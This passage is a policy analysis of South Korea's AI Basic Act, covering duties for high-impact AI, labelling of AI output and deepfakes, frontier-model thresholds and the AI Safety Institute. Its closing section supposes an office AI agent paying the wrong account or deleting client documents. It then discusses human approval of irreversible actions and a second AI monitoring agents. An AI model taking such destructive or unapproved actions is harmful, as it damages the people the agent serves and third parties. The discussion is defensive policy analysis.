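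Park also objects to the choice of assessor. MSIT assigns the task to "deployers", which it uses to mean companies that supply AI to someone else. A firm that uses hiring software would do the assessment better than the software's reseller, which has never met the applicants and would have to guess how each client will use the scores.

An amendment that became law in January 2026 requires assessments to reflect the characteristics of people who are vulnerable with regard to AI. The Act defines them as people who have difficulty using AI products. MSIT's draft Decree of May 2026 added jobseekers, women returning to work after a career break, farmers, fishers and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region, according to Shin & Kim's newsletter on the draft. The government approved the revised Decree on 14 July, according to MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic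 AI Act* (2026). A further bill would add children and adolescents to the group. Difficulty using AI is a different problem from unfair treatment by AI systems. Jobseekers may well face both, but someone with little credit history can be skilled at using chatbots and still be at particular risk from a loan model.

From 28 February 2027, another statute, the Act on Promotion of AI and Data-Based Administration, will impose a firmer duty on public bodies by requiring them to assess the impact of AI they deploy. Someone refused a public benefit will then have more protection on this point than someone refused a job by a private company.

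### Whether the duties protect users or affected persons

Article 34 requires operators to protect "users", and MSIT counts a hospital or hiring firm that buys AI for its own work as a user. Park argues that this reading changed the purpose of the high-impact rules without changing the statute. The Act says little about which company owes which duty, as ZwillGen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* also notes, so MSIT had considerable room to interpret it.

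MSIT excluded two groups from the definition of a deployer: companies that use AI internally to develop what their own business needs, and companies that supply the results of AI as their product or service. Most organisations that use AI on patients, passengers or job applicants belong to one of these groups. The guidelines passed their duties to developers and resellers, which mostly deal with business customers, so those customers became the protected party. For example, a railway company now counts as a user whom its AI supplier must protect, while its passengers are affected persons with no claim to the same protection.

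MSIT's reason was the cost to the rest of the economy. If every firm that uses AI for an important decision were an operator, the Act would regulate hospitals, banks and employers across the country, many of which have no AI specialists. The ministry's wish to avoid this is understandable, and the Act's repeated use of "provide" gives some support to the ministry's reading. But a concern about small employers could have justified lighter duties for them, and it doesn't explain why a large hospital needs protection from its software supplier.

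Park suspects that MSIT's background in telecoms contributed to its reading. A telephone company can have great power over its customers, including businesses, so telecoms law protects users. An AI developer rarely has such power over a bank or hospital, and they can settle their obligations by contract. The duties guideline nevertheless says that operators should make an effort to compensate users after an incident, which would include banks and hospitals. Park compares AI rules with environmental law, which protects everyone a product may harm, not only its buyer. The comparison is persuasive whether or not he is right about the influence of telecoms.

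The guideline places much of the burden on developers, who are expected to monitor systems in operation, collect feedback, carry out regular checks and train users. A developer that sells software to a hospital may have no access to it afterwards, and one that publishes an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run, may not know who its users are. Resellers, often start-ups, have similar duties for systems they did not build, while the organisation that controls how the AI affects people has the fewest duties.

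MSIT has tried to fix some of this through advice in its guideline. When the user is not the person the AI affects, MSIT advises operators to design their protection plan with affected people in mind and to consider their opinions every quarter or half-year. A vendor of hiring software that followed this advice would think about job applicants. Park objects that the advice has no basis in the statute and will confuse companies. It is better than nothing for applicants, but they cannot rely on it, and the vendor has no obvious way to reach them.

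The guideline also contradicts MSIT's reading in one place. One of its frequently asked questions is from a company that buys a system from a developer and "simply operates" it. MSIT's answer treats the company as a deployer, which must have a plan for operating risks but can adopt the developer's measures. On the ministry's stricter reading, a company that only operates a system for itself would be a user and would not need a plan. The question could refer to a firm that uses the system to serve its own customers, but it does not specify this.

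While MSIT was drafting the rules, CCIA (2025), a US technology trade association, asked for the Decree to separate developers' duties from deployers' and to limit "user" to the final recipient of the product, excluding companies that build AI into their own services. Korean civic groups also consider the roles unclear, and since their interests differ from those of CCIA's members, this agreement is some evidence that the roles are unclear.

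The presidential council wants the Act to protect affected persons instead of users. It has also told MSIT to allocate duties more clearly among developers, distributors and deployers, and to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact class. MSIT has formed a task force for the amendment. Park's own proposal would protect applicants less than one would expect from his criticism. He would make deployers tell affected people about the AI, but would remove most duties at the deployment stage and at first require impact assessments only from public bodies. Sectoral laws would have to provide the remaining protection. That could work for medical devices, which have their own strict law, but hiring and lending would need closer attention.

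### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose a bank builds a model that scores loan applicants, and its staff see the score before approving or rejecting each loan. Article 2(4) names loan assessments, so the system falls within a covered area. Whether its effect is significant depends on how the bank uses the score. If staff reject everyone below a certain score, AI clearly has a significant effect on the review. If they treat the score as one item in a long file and often decide against it, the bank has a better case that the system is not high-impact.

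The bank can also object at an earlier stage that it is not an AI business operator, because it provides customers with loans and uses the AI only internally. On this reading, the bank would owe the applicant nothing under the Act, not even advance notice that AI is involved. 김 reported that Kang Ji-won wants lawmakers to rule this reading out.

MSIT's guideline strengthens the argument that the bank is not covered, because it excludes companies that use AI internally and companies that supply its results. A court could still reject that argument. Articles 33 and 34 cover services "using" AI, which fairly describes lending that depends on an AI score, and parliament is unlikely to have named loan assessments while meaning to exclude the banks that make them. But the definition of a deployer refers to AI that a developer "provides", and here the bank made the model itself, so even Park's broader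 reading of "deployer" might not cover it. Amending the Act would be safer than waiting for a court to decide.

If the bank does count as an operator, it has to go through every step:

- It reviews the model before using it and, if unsure, asks MSIT to confirm whether it is high-impact.
- Its risk plan covers errors such as rejecting creditworthy people because their past records are sparse, and it tests for them.
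- It prepares an explanation of the score, the main criteria and the training data. An applicant with a rejection needs more than a general description of the model.
- It sets up a way for applicants to object and have someone re-examine the decision.
- It names a person who can suspend the scoring, publishes that person's contact details with the main points of its plans, and keeps its records for five years.
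- It makes an effort to assess the effects on fundamental rights, with no penalty if it does not.

In this case the applicant would probably be both the user, because they receive the service, and the affected person, so the dispute over whom the Act protects would matter much less.

If the bank is not an operator, the applicant has to rely on other laws. Article 36-2 of the Credit Information Act lets people ask credit bureaus and certain financial companies whether they use automated evaluation and, if so, what the result, main criteria and underlying information were. According to BC Card's request form, people can also submit favourable information, have errors corrected and ask for a new result. The company can refuse in some cases, for instance if someone exercises these rights three or more times over the same transaction. These rights are more concrete than anything the AI Basic Act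 offers the applicant. They also partly answer Kang Ji-won's concern that people cannot contest AI they don't know about, since people can ask whether the company uses it, although they still have to think of asking.

The Personal Information Protection Act gives people the right to refuse or question a fully automated decision, which the law firm Yoon & Yang dates to March 2024. That right is unlikely to help here because staff make the final decision. Financial regulators encourage this arrangement. Their revised AI guidelines, in effect since 22 June 2026, give employees final responsibility for decisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Fully Support AX in Finance* (2026). Shin & Kim's *세종 Financial Regulation Review* (2026) adds that financial companies should put consumers' interests first when they use AI. A bank that follows this advice properly treats applicants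 better. But having an employee make the final decision also takes it out of the privacy law's rule on full automation and weakens the case that the bank's model is high-impact, even if the employee does little more than approve the score.

If the bank buys the same model from a vendor, the vendor is clearly an operator because it provides AI. It must classify the system, manage its risks and document its training data. On MSIT's reading, the bank is the vendor's user, and the applicant has no direct claim on either under Article 34.

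| Situation | Who has the Article 34 duties | Whom they protect |
|---|---|---|
| Bank builds the model and is not an operator | Nobody | Nobody |
| Bank builds the model and is an operator | The bank | Probably the applicant |
| Bank buys the model and is a user, as MSIT reads the Act | The vendor | The bank, with advice to consider the applicant |
| Bank buys the model and is a deployer, as Park reads the Act | The vendor and the bank | Possibly the applicant, if the loan counts as an AI service |

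The first and third rows are the most likely in practice while MSIT's guidelines stand. The difference between them has little to do with risk, since the applicant faces the same score and the same possible rejection in both. But a bank that builds its own model may have no legal duties to test it, whereas the supplier of a purchased model does. This gives a large bank with its own data scientists a reason to build its model rather than buy one.

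## Labelling AI output and the response to deepfakes

Article 31 of the AI Basic Act affects many more companies than the rules on high-impact AI, because it also covers generative AI, from chatbots to photo apps. It gives AI business operators three duties:

- Advance notice: an operator must tell users beforehand that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI.
- Labelling: an operator that provides generative AI, or a product or service using it, must mark the output as AI-generated.
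- Deepfake disclosure: an operator that provides artificial sound, images or video that are hard to tell from real ones must disclose this in a way users clearly recognise.

The deepfake duty in Article 31(3) is wider than its name suggests. It doesn't mention real people, sexual content or an intention to deceive, so a photorealistic picture of a kitchen that doesn't exist could fall under it. It also overlaps with the labelling duty, which Park attributes to a drafting error. The practical difference is that a hidden mark can be enough for ordinary output, while a deepfake needs one that people can see or hear. The rules are looser for artistic and creative works. A film, for instance, can disclose its deepfakes before or after the main content to avoid spoiling the viewing.

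Under Article 23 of the Enforcement Decree, a company may be exempt from some or all of these duties if its use of AI is obvious from the service's name or screen, or if the AI is only for internal work. The minister can add further exceptions by notice.

### Who has to notify and label

MSIT revised its transparency guideline on 27 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Republic of Korea*. The guideline places transparency duties on companies that provide AI products or services directly to users. People who use AI as a tool for their own work or art have no such duties, according to Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?*

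Shin & Kim illustrate this with software that makes actors look younger. The company that develops the software and the one that offers it to film studios both have duties, but the film producer, the streaming platform and the viewers do not. In Park's slightly different reading, the guidelines impose the transparency duties only on deployers in MSIT's sense. The two readings differ only when another company supplies the developer's software to the user.

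The Act requires companies to notify users in advance. A company can easily put this notice in a contract, on packaging, in a manual, on the screen or on a sign in a shop, but Park doubts that such general disclosure always satisfies the Act. He also sees little point in the notice where users already know that they are dealing with AI.

### What counts as a mark

MSIT is more lenient about output that stays inside a service. A chatbot can show a notice at the start or keep a logo on the screen. A game can identify an AI character in the character's name or first line of dialogue, and announce AI-generated voices when the player logs in.

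Output that users can download or share needs a mark of its own, even if the service has already told them about the AI. The guideline accepts these methods:

| Output | Mark that people can perceive | Machine-readable mark |
|---|---|---|
| Text file | Note in the header | Metadata |
| Image | Logo in the picture | Digital watermark or metadata |
| Video | Logo on part of the screen, or a notice at the start | Digital watermark or metadata |
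| Audio | Spoken notice at the start | Audio watermark or metadata |
| Deepfake video | Logo or other notice throughout | Not sufficient |

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the author or date. A machine-readable digital watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself.

A company that chooses a machine-readable mark must also tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI generated the output. If the user downloads the output, the company gives this notice at the time of the download. Park reports that the chair of parliament's science and ICT committee told MSIT to put this requirement in the Decree.

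According to 조, some critics say the extra notice makes hidden marks almost useless in practice. That seems exaggerated, since one line of text at download is not much of a burden. A better objection is that the notice reaches only the person who asked for the image, who already knows it came from AI. The people they send it to won't see the notice, because it isn't part of the file, and they would need software to read the hidden mark.

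Companies are also unsure whether metadata is enough under the Decree, according to 정주연 (2026) in *AI기본법 ‘표시의무’, 현장은 무엇을 고민하는가*, a paper for the start-up support organisation Startup Alliance. One such metadata standard is C2PA, which the industry uses to record a file's origin and later edits. The Decree's wording largely answers the question, since metadata is enough for ordinary output only with the extra notice.

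### An advertisement made with another firm's model

Suppose a cosmetics company subscribes to another firm's image generator and uses it to make an advertisement. The picture looks like a photograph of a woman with flawless skin, but the woman doesn't exist.

As the operator, the image firm must state in its terms or on the screen that the tool runs on generative AI. Because the picture is hard to tell from a real one, the firm must also put a visible mark on it, such as a logo. For an obvious cartoon, metadata and a notice at download would have been enough. The firm might argue that an advertisement is a creative work and needs only a discreet mark, but 정주연 lists advertising among the fields where the limits of that exception are unclear.

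The cosmetics company is only a user. Shin & Kim classify a film producer who puts AI-generated effects in a movie the same way. In August 2026, Jeong Ho-seon, a lawyer at the firm Hwawoo, similarly advised game companies that a studio may have no labelling duty if it uses a commercial AI tool only for internal development, but that it acquires one if it builds generative AI into the game itself (문 2026, *"AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?"*).

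The cosmetics company can therefore crop out the logo and publish the picture without breaching Article 31. Shin & Kim note that the Act gives no basis for penalising anyone but an operator when a mark disappears during distribution. Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, could still apply.

A cosmetics company that puts an image generator on its website so that customers can see themselves wearing its lipstick is providing an AI service, and has to notify them and label the results. An advertising agency that gives clients a tool for making their own pictures is also a deployer. MSIT does not count delivering a finished picture as providing an AI service, because the agency is supplying only the result of AI.

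The advertisement might mislead a shopper who sees it, and Article 31 helps her only if the image firm's logo remains in it. Shin & Kim mention a bill that would close part of this gap by amending the Network Act, a statute on online services, to require those who publish advertisements to label them.

Social media and streaming platforms raise the same problem. Park Ji-yeon, head of the technology and media group at the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, pointed out in November 2026 that the Act does not require these platforms to label AI output, even though it spreads on them. 홍 (2026) reported the remarks and the call for a separate law in *AI 생성물 표시, 유통 플랫폼 책임은 공백*.

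### The sexual deepfakes of 2024

In August 2024 Korean media reported that users of the messaging app Telegram were sharing fake sexual images of women and girls, often people they knew. Many of the victims were school pupils or students. The National Police Agency recorded 1,202 cases of deepfake sex crime that year, up from 180 in 2023 and 156 in 2021. Part of the increase is probably because victims were more willing to report after the news coverage. Police caught 682 suspects in 2024, and 548 of them (80%) were teenagers.

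On 28 August 2024, MSIT said the AI Basic Act would require watermarks on generative AI content to counter deepfakes, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT to Promote Legislation on Generative AI Watermark*. It also said it would continue research on detecting and blocking deepfakes.

Parliament amended the special law on sexual crimes on 26 September 2024, three months before it passed the AI Basic Act. The maximum prison sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes rose from five years to seven, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the maker intended to distribute the images. Possessing, buying, storing or watching them also became a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won. A parallel amendment on offences against minors set a minimum sentence of three years for using sexual exploitation material to threaten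 a child.

Dropping the need to prove intent mattered because people who made such images could previously claim they were only for private use. The new offences of possessing and watching such material also allow viewers to be prosecuted, which no labelling rule could do. But many suspects were teenagers, some too young for criminal punishment, so longer sentences can deter only some of the people involved.

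By the spring of 2024, parliament had already amended the election law to ban making and spreading political deepfakes during election periods, according to the law firm 화우 (2024). Like the law on sexual deepfakes, this ban applies to individuals, whereas Article 31 applies only to businesses that provide AI.

### What labels can do against someone who means harm

Labels would have done little to help the victims of the 2024 deepfakes. A pupil who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate is a user, so Article 31 does not apply to him. Park makes this point about deepfakes in general, since end users are responsible for most of them. The pupil could also avoid companies that follow the rules by running an openly available model on his own computer without adding a label, or by using an anonymous service abroad. The Act covers foreign services that affect Korean users, but an operator that hides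 its identity is unlikely to obey a labelling rule.

A mark that stays on the image may stop viewers from believing the picture is real, but the picture still humiliates the victim.

Removing a mark is often easy. Park notes that a user can remove a visible one by cropping a picture or trimming a clip. Text loses its label when someone copies it into another website, and 정주연 adds that screen captures, editing and re-uploading can remove marks from images and video. Some hidden watermarks are harder to remove, but they help only if someone checks for them. Park argues that platforms and other distributors would have to agree on technical specifications and develop shared detection tools. Article 31 doesn't require platforms to do either.

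Labels are more useful when nobody is trying to hide the use of AI. If someone shares a realistic video as a joke and strangers pass it on, a label can prevent them from being misled unintentionally. Fraudsters also have to remove the label, which a careless one may fail to do. However, 정주연 warns that people who see labels on everything may stop noticing them, including on dangerous deepfakes. Viewers may also assume that an unlabelled picture is real, which would help fraudsters who remove the label.

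MSIT has called watermarks "a minimum safety measure" against the misuse of deepfakes. That fairly describes their value against accidental deception, but for sexual deepfakes it would be better to stop the tool from producing the image. Under the voluntary ethics principles of August 2026, suppliers should design their systems to do this. Article 31 does not require it, so a company could comply by clearly labelling an image that its system should never have generated.

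### Companies' questions and the bills of 2026

Transparency accounted for 212 of the 461 online questions that MSIT's support desk had received by September 2026, more than any other subject. Many of the difficulties 정주연 describes concern what counts as AI output. A person may write a text and have AI correct it, or design a picture and have AI fill in the background. Translation and speech-to-text tools may use the same technology as a chatbot, but they only convert existing content. The exception for obvious AI use could free some services from labelling, but companies have few examples of how it applies and may label more than they need to.

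Jeong, a lawyer, told game companies that they need not watermark every screenshot or recording players make, and that a general notice in the game and internal records of AI use would give them a sufficient legal defence. This advice is practical, since a single screenshot may combine many elements, only some of them made by AI. But it is hard to reconcile with the guideline's rule that exported output must carry its own mark.

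정주연 proposes matching the label to the risk. Deepfakes that violate a person's rights, false information about elections or finance, and fraudulent content would need strong, clear labels. Spelling correction, brightness adjustment and camera filters would need lighter labels or none. The principle is sound, but some of the proposed exemptions go too far. One covers AI care calls, where a vulnerable person has good reason to want to know that the caller is a machine.

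Two bills from July 2026 would change the labelling duty. Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party and 16 other members filed one on 8 July to exempt AI that merely assists with editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours, according to 안. 박수형 (2026) reported in *"생성형AI 표시 의무 일부 완화"* that Kim called it a reasonable adjustment of the duty. The exemption is reasonable for colour correction, but a new background can change what a picture means, for example by placing a politician at a meeting he never attended. An exemption limited to edits that don't change the meaning would be safer.

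Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party introduced the other bill on 26 July. It would require AI developers to add machine-readable marks, and companies that build services on their models to add labels that users can recognise. EU law divides the duties in a similar way. A legal expert quoted by 조 also favoured making developers responsible for hidden watermarks because they have the technical means to add them. In the cosmetics example, a hidden mark might survive after the company cropped out the logo. But the company would still be a user with no duty to label its advertisement, unless parliament also changed the definition of a deployer or a court rejected MSIT's reading of it.

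Neither change had become law as of the latest reports on the bills. On 7 August, seven of the summer's nine amendment bills were before the science and ICT committee, and the other two were still open for public comment. On 28 September, the committee was still reviewing the proposal to divide the duties.

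## Safety duties for frontier models

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act addresses the dangers of the most capable AI systems. Its main test is how much computing was used to train a system, so it can cover systems outside the high-impact areas. Park traces the article to the declarations that governments adopted at the AI summits in Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, and partly to a vetoed California bill.

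*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that Korean officials called these duties a world first when the Act took effect. They could be the first only among national governments, because a Californian law on frontier models had started to apply three weeks earlier.

### The conditions for coverage

A system falls under Article 32 only if it meets every condition in Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree:

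- Its training took at least 10²⁶ FLOPs in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- Its risks could have broad and significant effects on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

In Park's translation, Article 32 leaves only the amount of computation to the Decree. The government added the conditions on technology and risk, so the duties apply more narrowly than the statute's wording suggests. Companies are unlikely to challenge this, because the added conditions can only free them from duties.

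Neither addition has a defined measure. Read literally, the technology condition would release a developer from its duties once rivals overtook its model, even though the model could still help with a cyberattack as well as it did at release. The risk condition is circular, because a developer has to assess its system's risks to find out whether the law requires it to assess them. A careless company can decide that its model poses no broad risk and skip the assessment. Companies can ask MSIT to confirm whether a system is high-impact, but Article 32 provides no such procedure for frontier models.

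The computing condition is a numerical threshold, so developers can estimate before training starts whether a system will meet it. It also excludes start-ups, because they can't afford training runs of this size. The Decree applies the condition to all AI systems, including single-purpose ones such as weather forecasting systems, though few of those would meet the risk condition.

### Working out the training compute

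A simple formula gives a good estimate of the computing used to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Active parameters are the ones used to process a given token, which is a word or part of a word. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training needs per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

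Training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The threshold is about 37 times higher. A developer could reach it by making both the model and its training data about six times larger.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
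| Worked example | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 37 times below |
| Ten times the parameters | 300 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 times below |
| Ten times the parameters and data | 300 billion | 150 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 times above |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Not public | Not public | 3.8 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 3.8 times above |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ (estimate) | 5 times above |

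The figures for the two American models are projections by the research group Epoch AI. Park cites them but considers such forecasts speculative. He also reports that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026.

The formula covers the main training run. The Decree's threshold is cumulative, and a draft ministerial notice from 2026 would also count the computing used for data preparation and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Developers could exclude computing that did not substantially contribute to the model's performance, which might include failed experiments. But the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution, so two companies with the same training history could report different totals.

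### Whether any model meets the conditions

According to Jie, the government believed in January 2026 that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Neither Jie nor Park names a model that MSIT has placed under Article 32, so the article may have applied to no one when it took effect.

The government's view could be right despite the estimates for GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, because the estimates may be wrong and a model above the computing threshold still has to meet the other conditions. But it has become harder to defend for foreign models. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and the leading American companies have since released much stronger models, which probably took at least as much computing to train. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra as the start of an era of artificial general intelligence, according to 정 (2026), in *[이슈플러스] AGI 향해 질주하는 AI…속도조절론 속 한국 해법은 '안전한 가속'*. It would be strange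 for MSIT to decide that such a model doesn't use state-of-the-art technology.

A foreign developer may also need a representative in Korea. Article 36 requires one if the company's sales in the previous year were at least 1 trillion won in total or 10 billion won from AI, if it averaged at least a million Korean users in the last quarter of that year, or if it has been fined under the Act. The largest American developers probably exceed at least one of the sales or user thresholds.

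### What a developer must do

Under Article 32, an operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI system's life. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to MSIT. The ministry's guidelines assign these duties to developers, not to companies that only offer a service built on someone else's model.

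The details are left to the notice, which was still a draft in August 2026. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI, commented on the draft that month. Its comments describe three stages for reporting an incident to MSIT:

- Within 24 hours of learning about the incident, the company reports that it has happened.
- Within 7 days of that report, it describes its initial response.
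- Within 15 days of the same report, it explains the cause, the extent of the damage, how it has removed any remaining danger, and how it will prevent a repetition.

An incident is a case where an AI failure, or something similar, has actually violated someone's life, physical safety or fundamental rights, or seriously harmed public safety. The Alliance finds this definition too vague. The Korean constitution protects many rights, including privacy, property and the choice of an occupation, so a company can't easily tell which violations are serious enough to report. The Alliance wants the notice to specify deaths, serious injuries and major property damage.

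That list would make reporting more predictable, but it would leave out serious harms, such as a model exposing the private records of thousands of people. It would be better to keep fundamental rights in the definition and add a minimum level of severity.

The Alliance also asks that the 24 hours start only when a company has confirmed an incident. This would reward slow investigations. In the first report, a company only has to say that something has happened, which it can do while still looking for the cause. The objection to the 15-day deadline is stronger, since finding the cause of a failure in a large model can take much longer. MSIT could keep the deadline and accept an interim report.

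### Models that cross the threshold after a change

Under the draft, if a company substantially modifies an AI system and this brings the system under Article 32, that company takes on all the duties. For example, a developer might train a model with 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, just under the threshold. If another company fine-tunes it with a further 3 × 10²⁴, the total passes the threshold, reaching 1.01 × 10²⁶. The second company would then have to assess risks from the original training, which it may know very little about, while the original developer would have no duties under the article.

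The Alliance proposes limiting the second company's duties to the risks that its own changes create. This is fair to that company, but nobody would then have to assess the original model, which accounts for 97% of the computing. MSIT could fix this by requiring the original developer to share its test results. Few companies are likely to be in this position soon, since ordinary fine-tuning can push a model over the threshold only if it is already very close.

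It is also unclear whether the duties apply to a model or to each system built on it. Hundreds of products, from translation tools to chatbots, can use the same language model. The Alliance wants the duties to apply to models only, which makes sense for the computing test and for most risk assessment. But incidents happen in products, and the model's developer may not hear about one unless the company that runs the product reports it.

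The Alliance asked MSIT to postpone the notice altogether. It belongs to a study group on improving the Act that MSIT launched in March 2026. The group is expected to examine whether training compute is still the right test and who should have the duties. Companies would waste some effort if the rules changed soon after they had prepared for them. But without the notice, the Act has no detailed binding rules for reporting a frontier model's failures, and the study group could take a long time to agree.

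### What Article 32 leaves out

Article 32 requires developers to submit their results to MSIT but not to publish them, so researchers, customers and the public may never see them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could be dangerous. Developers could publish a summary of the tests and the remaining risks without creating this danger.

The article also does not require outside testing. A company can choose the tests, run them on its own model and report the results. MSIT would need its own experts to notice if a test was missing or too easy.

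The draft notice matters because neither the Act nor the conditions in the Decree set deadlines for reporting incidents. Article 32 also sets no date for submitting risk assessment results. It leaves the arrangements to the notice and does not itself require that MSIT receive the results before the model goes on sale.

Article 32 gives MSIT no power to approve a model or hold back its release. MSIT can order a company to correct a breach, and Jie reports that the company is fined only if it ignores the order. MSIT could use the duty to reduce risks against a dangerous model by arguing that the developer hadn't reduced them enough. But neither Article 32 nor the Korean companies' safety frameworks define how much risk makes a model too dangerous to release.

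### The AI Safety Institute

The AI Safety Institute, which wrote the ministry's guideline on Article 32, is the body best placed to check developers' work. It opened on 27 November 2024, a month before parliament passed the Act. Article 12 is now its legal basis (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

The institute, in Seongnam, south of Seoul, tests Korean and foreign models for potentially dangerous abilities. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, these include cyberattacks, threats to national security and autonomous action by AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks. Its director, Kim Myung-ju, told 김 in an interview on 19 November 2026 that in its first two years the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the government's sovereign model competition, taken part in evaluations at Kakao and the National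 Assembly before they put AI into use, and studied the safety of agents with a research institute in Singapore.

A Korean institute can find problems that foreign tests miss, because the same model may behave less safely in Korean than in English. Kim also wants other countries to accept Korean results so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in each market.

AI agents have made safety testing more difficult. A list of questions can't show what a model will do when it can open files and run programs, so evaluators put the agent in a simulated environment and watch it complete a whole task. For cyberattacks, they need to see whether it can find a weakness, break into a system and reach a target, whereas earlier tests might have set separate security puzzles. The new tests take longer and evaluators have to repeat them, which requires more computing and money.

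Only six of the institute's staff carry out technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). Its budget and computing resources are also well below those of its British, American and Japanese counterparts. Six people could examine a few models thoroughly, but they could not evaluate every important release across cybersecurity, chemistry, biology and agent behaviour. Kim proposes developing private firms that specialise in particular risks, because testing whether a model helps with dangerous chemicals requires different expertise from testing whether a product makes teenagers dependent.

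Even with more staff, the institute would depend on developers' goodwill. Kim told 김 that companies do not invite the institute to evaluate a model just because the institute wants to, and that Korea has to secure access through diplomacy and new rules. The institute can test a foreign model once it is on sale in Korea, but by then the public is already exposed to any danger it poses.

Kim also said that the institute provides evidence but does not license models or stop their release. Companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict a dangerous function. Companies may be more open with an adviser than with a regulator. But the arrangement works only if someone else can act on the advice, and Article 32 gives MSIT no clear power to do so before release.

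The institute has asked the government for a test facility with no connection to outside networks, where Korean companies could safely try out risky systems. It also plans a public website for reporting AI harms, which could open in early 2027. The site would give people information or refer them to the responsible authority. On 12 November 2026, MSIT and the institute launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks the reports, uses them in its research and passes them on to the companies. The reports could reveal everyday failures that a laboratory test would miss, but volunteers are unlikely to discover that a model can help build a weapon.

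### The debate on slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US company Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most powerful systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported slower development. According to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, Amodei wanted models that reached a certain level of ability to pass outside evaluation and safety checks, but did not propose stopping research. President Trump objected to regulation because the United States might fall behind China.

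윤 sees a similarity with Article 32, which also adds safety duties once a system crosses a threshold. The similarity is limited because the Korean threshold is based on training compute instead of ability, and crossing it does not lead to an outside evaluation.

Bae Kyung-hoon, deputy prime minister and head of MSIT, rejected a slowdown on 16 September. He wrote on social media that a leading country has room to adjust its speed, but a country catching up and trying to create new markets does not. He argued that Korea should accelerate research and use while fitting brakes that work. 박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, reads this as an official commitment to faster development, including a national frontier model. Bae preferred the term "responsibility for speed", meaning that safety should keep up with development.

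His argument is convincing against a pause that only Korea observes, but much weaker against checkpoints, which American companies would probably reach first. Korea could therefore support checkpoints now with little burden on its own developers. Checkpoints would constrain those developers if a Korean model caught up, but by then Korea could no longer claim an exemption for being behind.

The budget also raises doubts about the safety measures. For 2027 the government plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion on safety and trust, a ratio of 224 to 1. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports these figures, which Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly's science and ICT committee, obtained from MSIT. The ratio exaggerates the imbalance, since chips and data centres cost far more than evaluators. Still,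 a small share of the infrastructure money would pay for many more than six evaluators.

MSIT started revising its guideline on high-impact AI in September, according to 이. The revision should clarify which systems are subject to risk management duties, but it concerns high-impact uses and would not add a check on frontier models.

The presidential council on AI held its seminar on the slowdown on 1 October. The council's standing vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said Korea must acquire safe frontier AI if it wants to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to 서. The industry representatives and experts there broadly shared the Upstage chief executive's objection to slowing down alone. Lee Han-ul's call for an independent Korean capacity to evaluate models was the most practical proposal, because Korean companies and public bodies will use foreign frontier models whether or not development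 slows.

### Risks that neither category covers

Choi Dae-seon made a more basic criticism at the seminar, that neither the high-impact areas nor the computing threshold fits general-purpose models.

For example, an office assistant might read a firm's email, edit its files and pay its invoices, using a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. Its supplier would have no duty under Articles 32 or 34 to limit what the assistant can do, because office work is not a listed high-impact area and the model is far below the computing threshold. The supplier would have to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI and label its output, but this would not stop the assistant from paying the wrong account or deleting a client's documents.

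The client in this example never used the AI. Kim Myung-ju made the same point to 김, warning that an agent can harm people through a task someone else gave it. He would separate mistakes that are easy to correct from actions that are hard to undo, and require a person to approve payments or the deletion of important files. He also wants a second AI to monitor agents, since people can't watch every step. Finally, he wants records that show whether the instructions or the AI's judgement caused an accident.

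Training compute is a poor guide to such risks because the danger depends partly on what the agent can access. A model that is fairly harmless in a chat window is much more dangerous when it has a company's bank login. Developers can also train a small model on a larger model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's abilities using much less compute.

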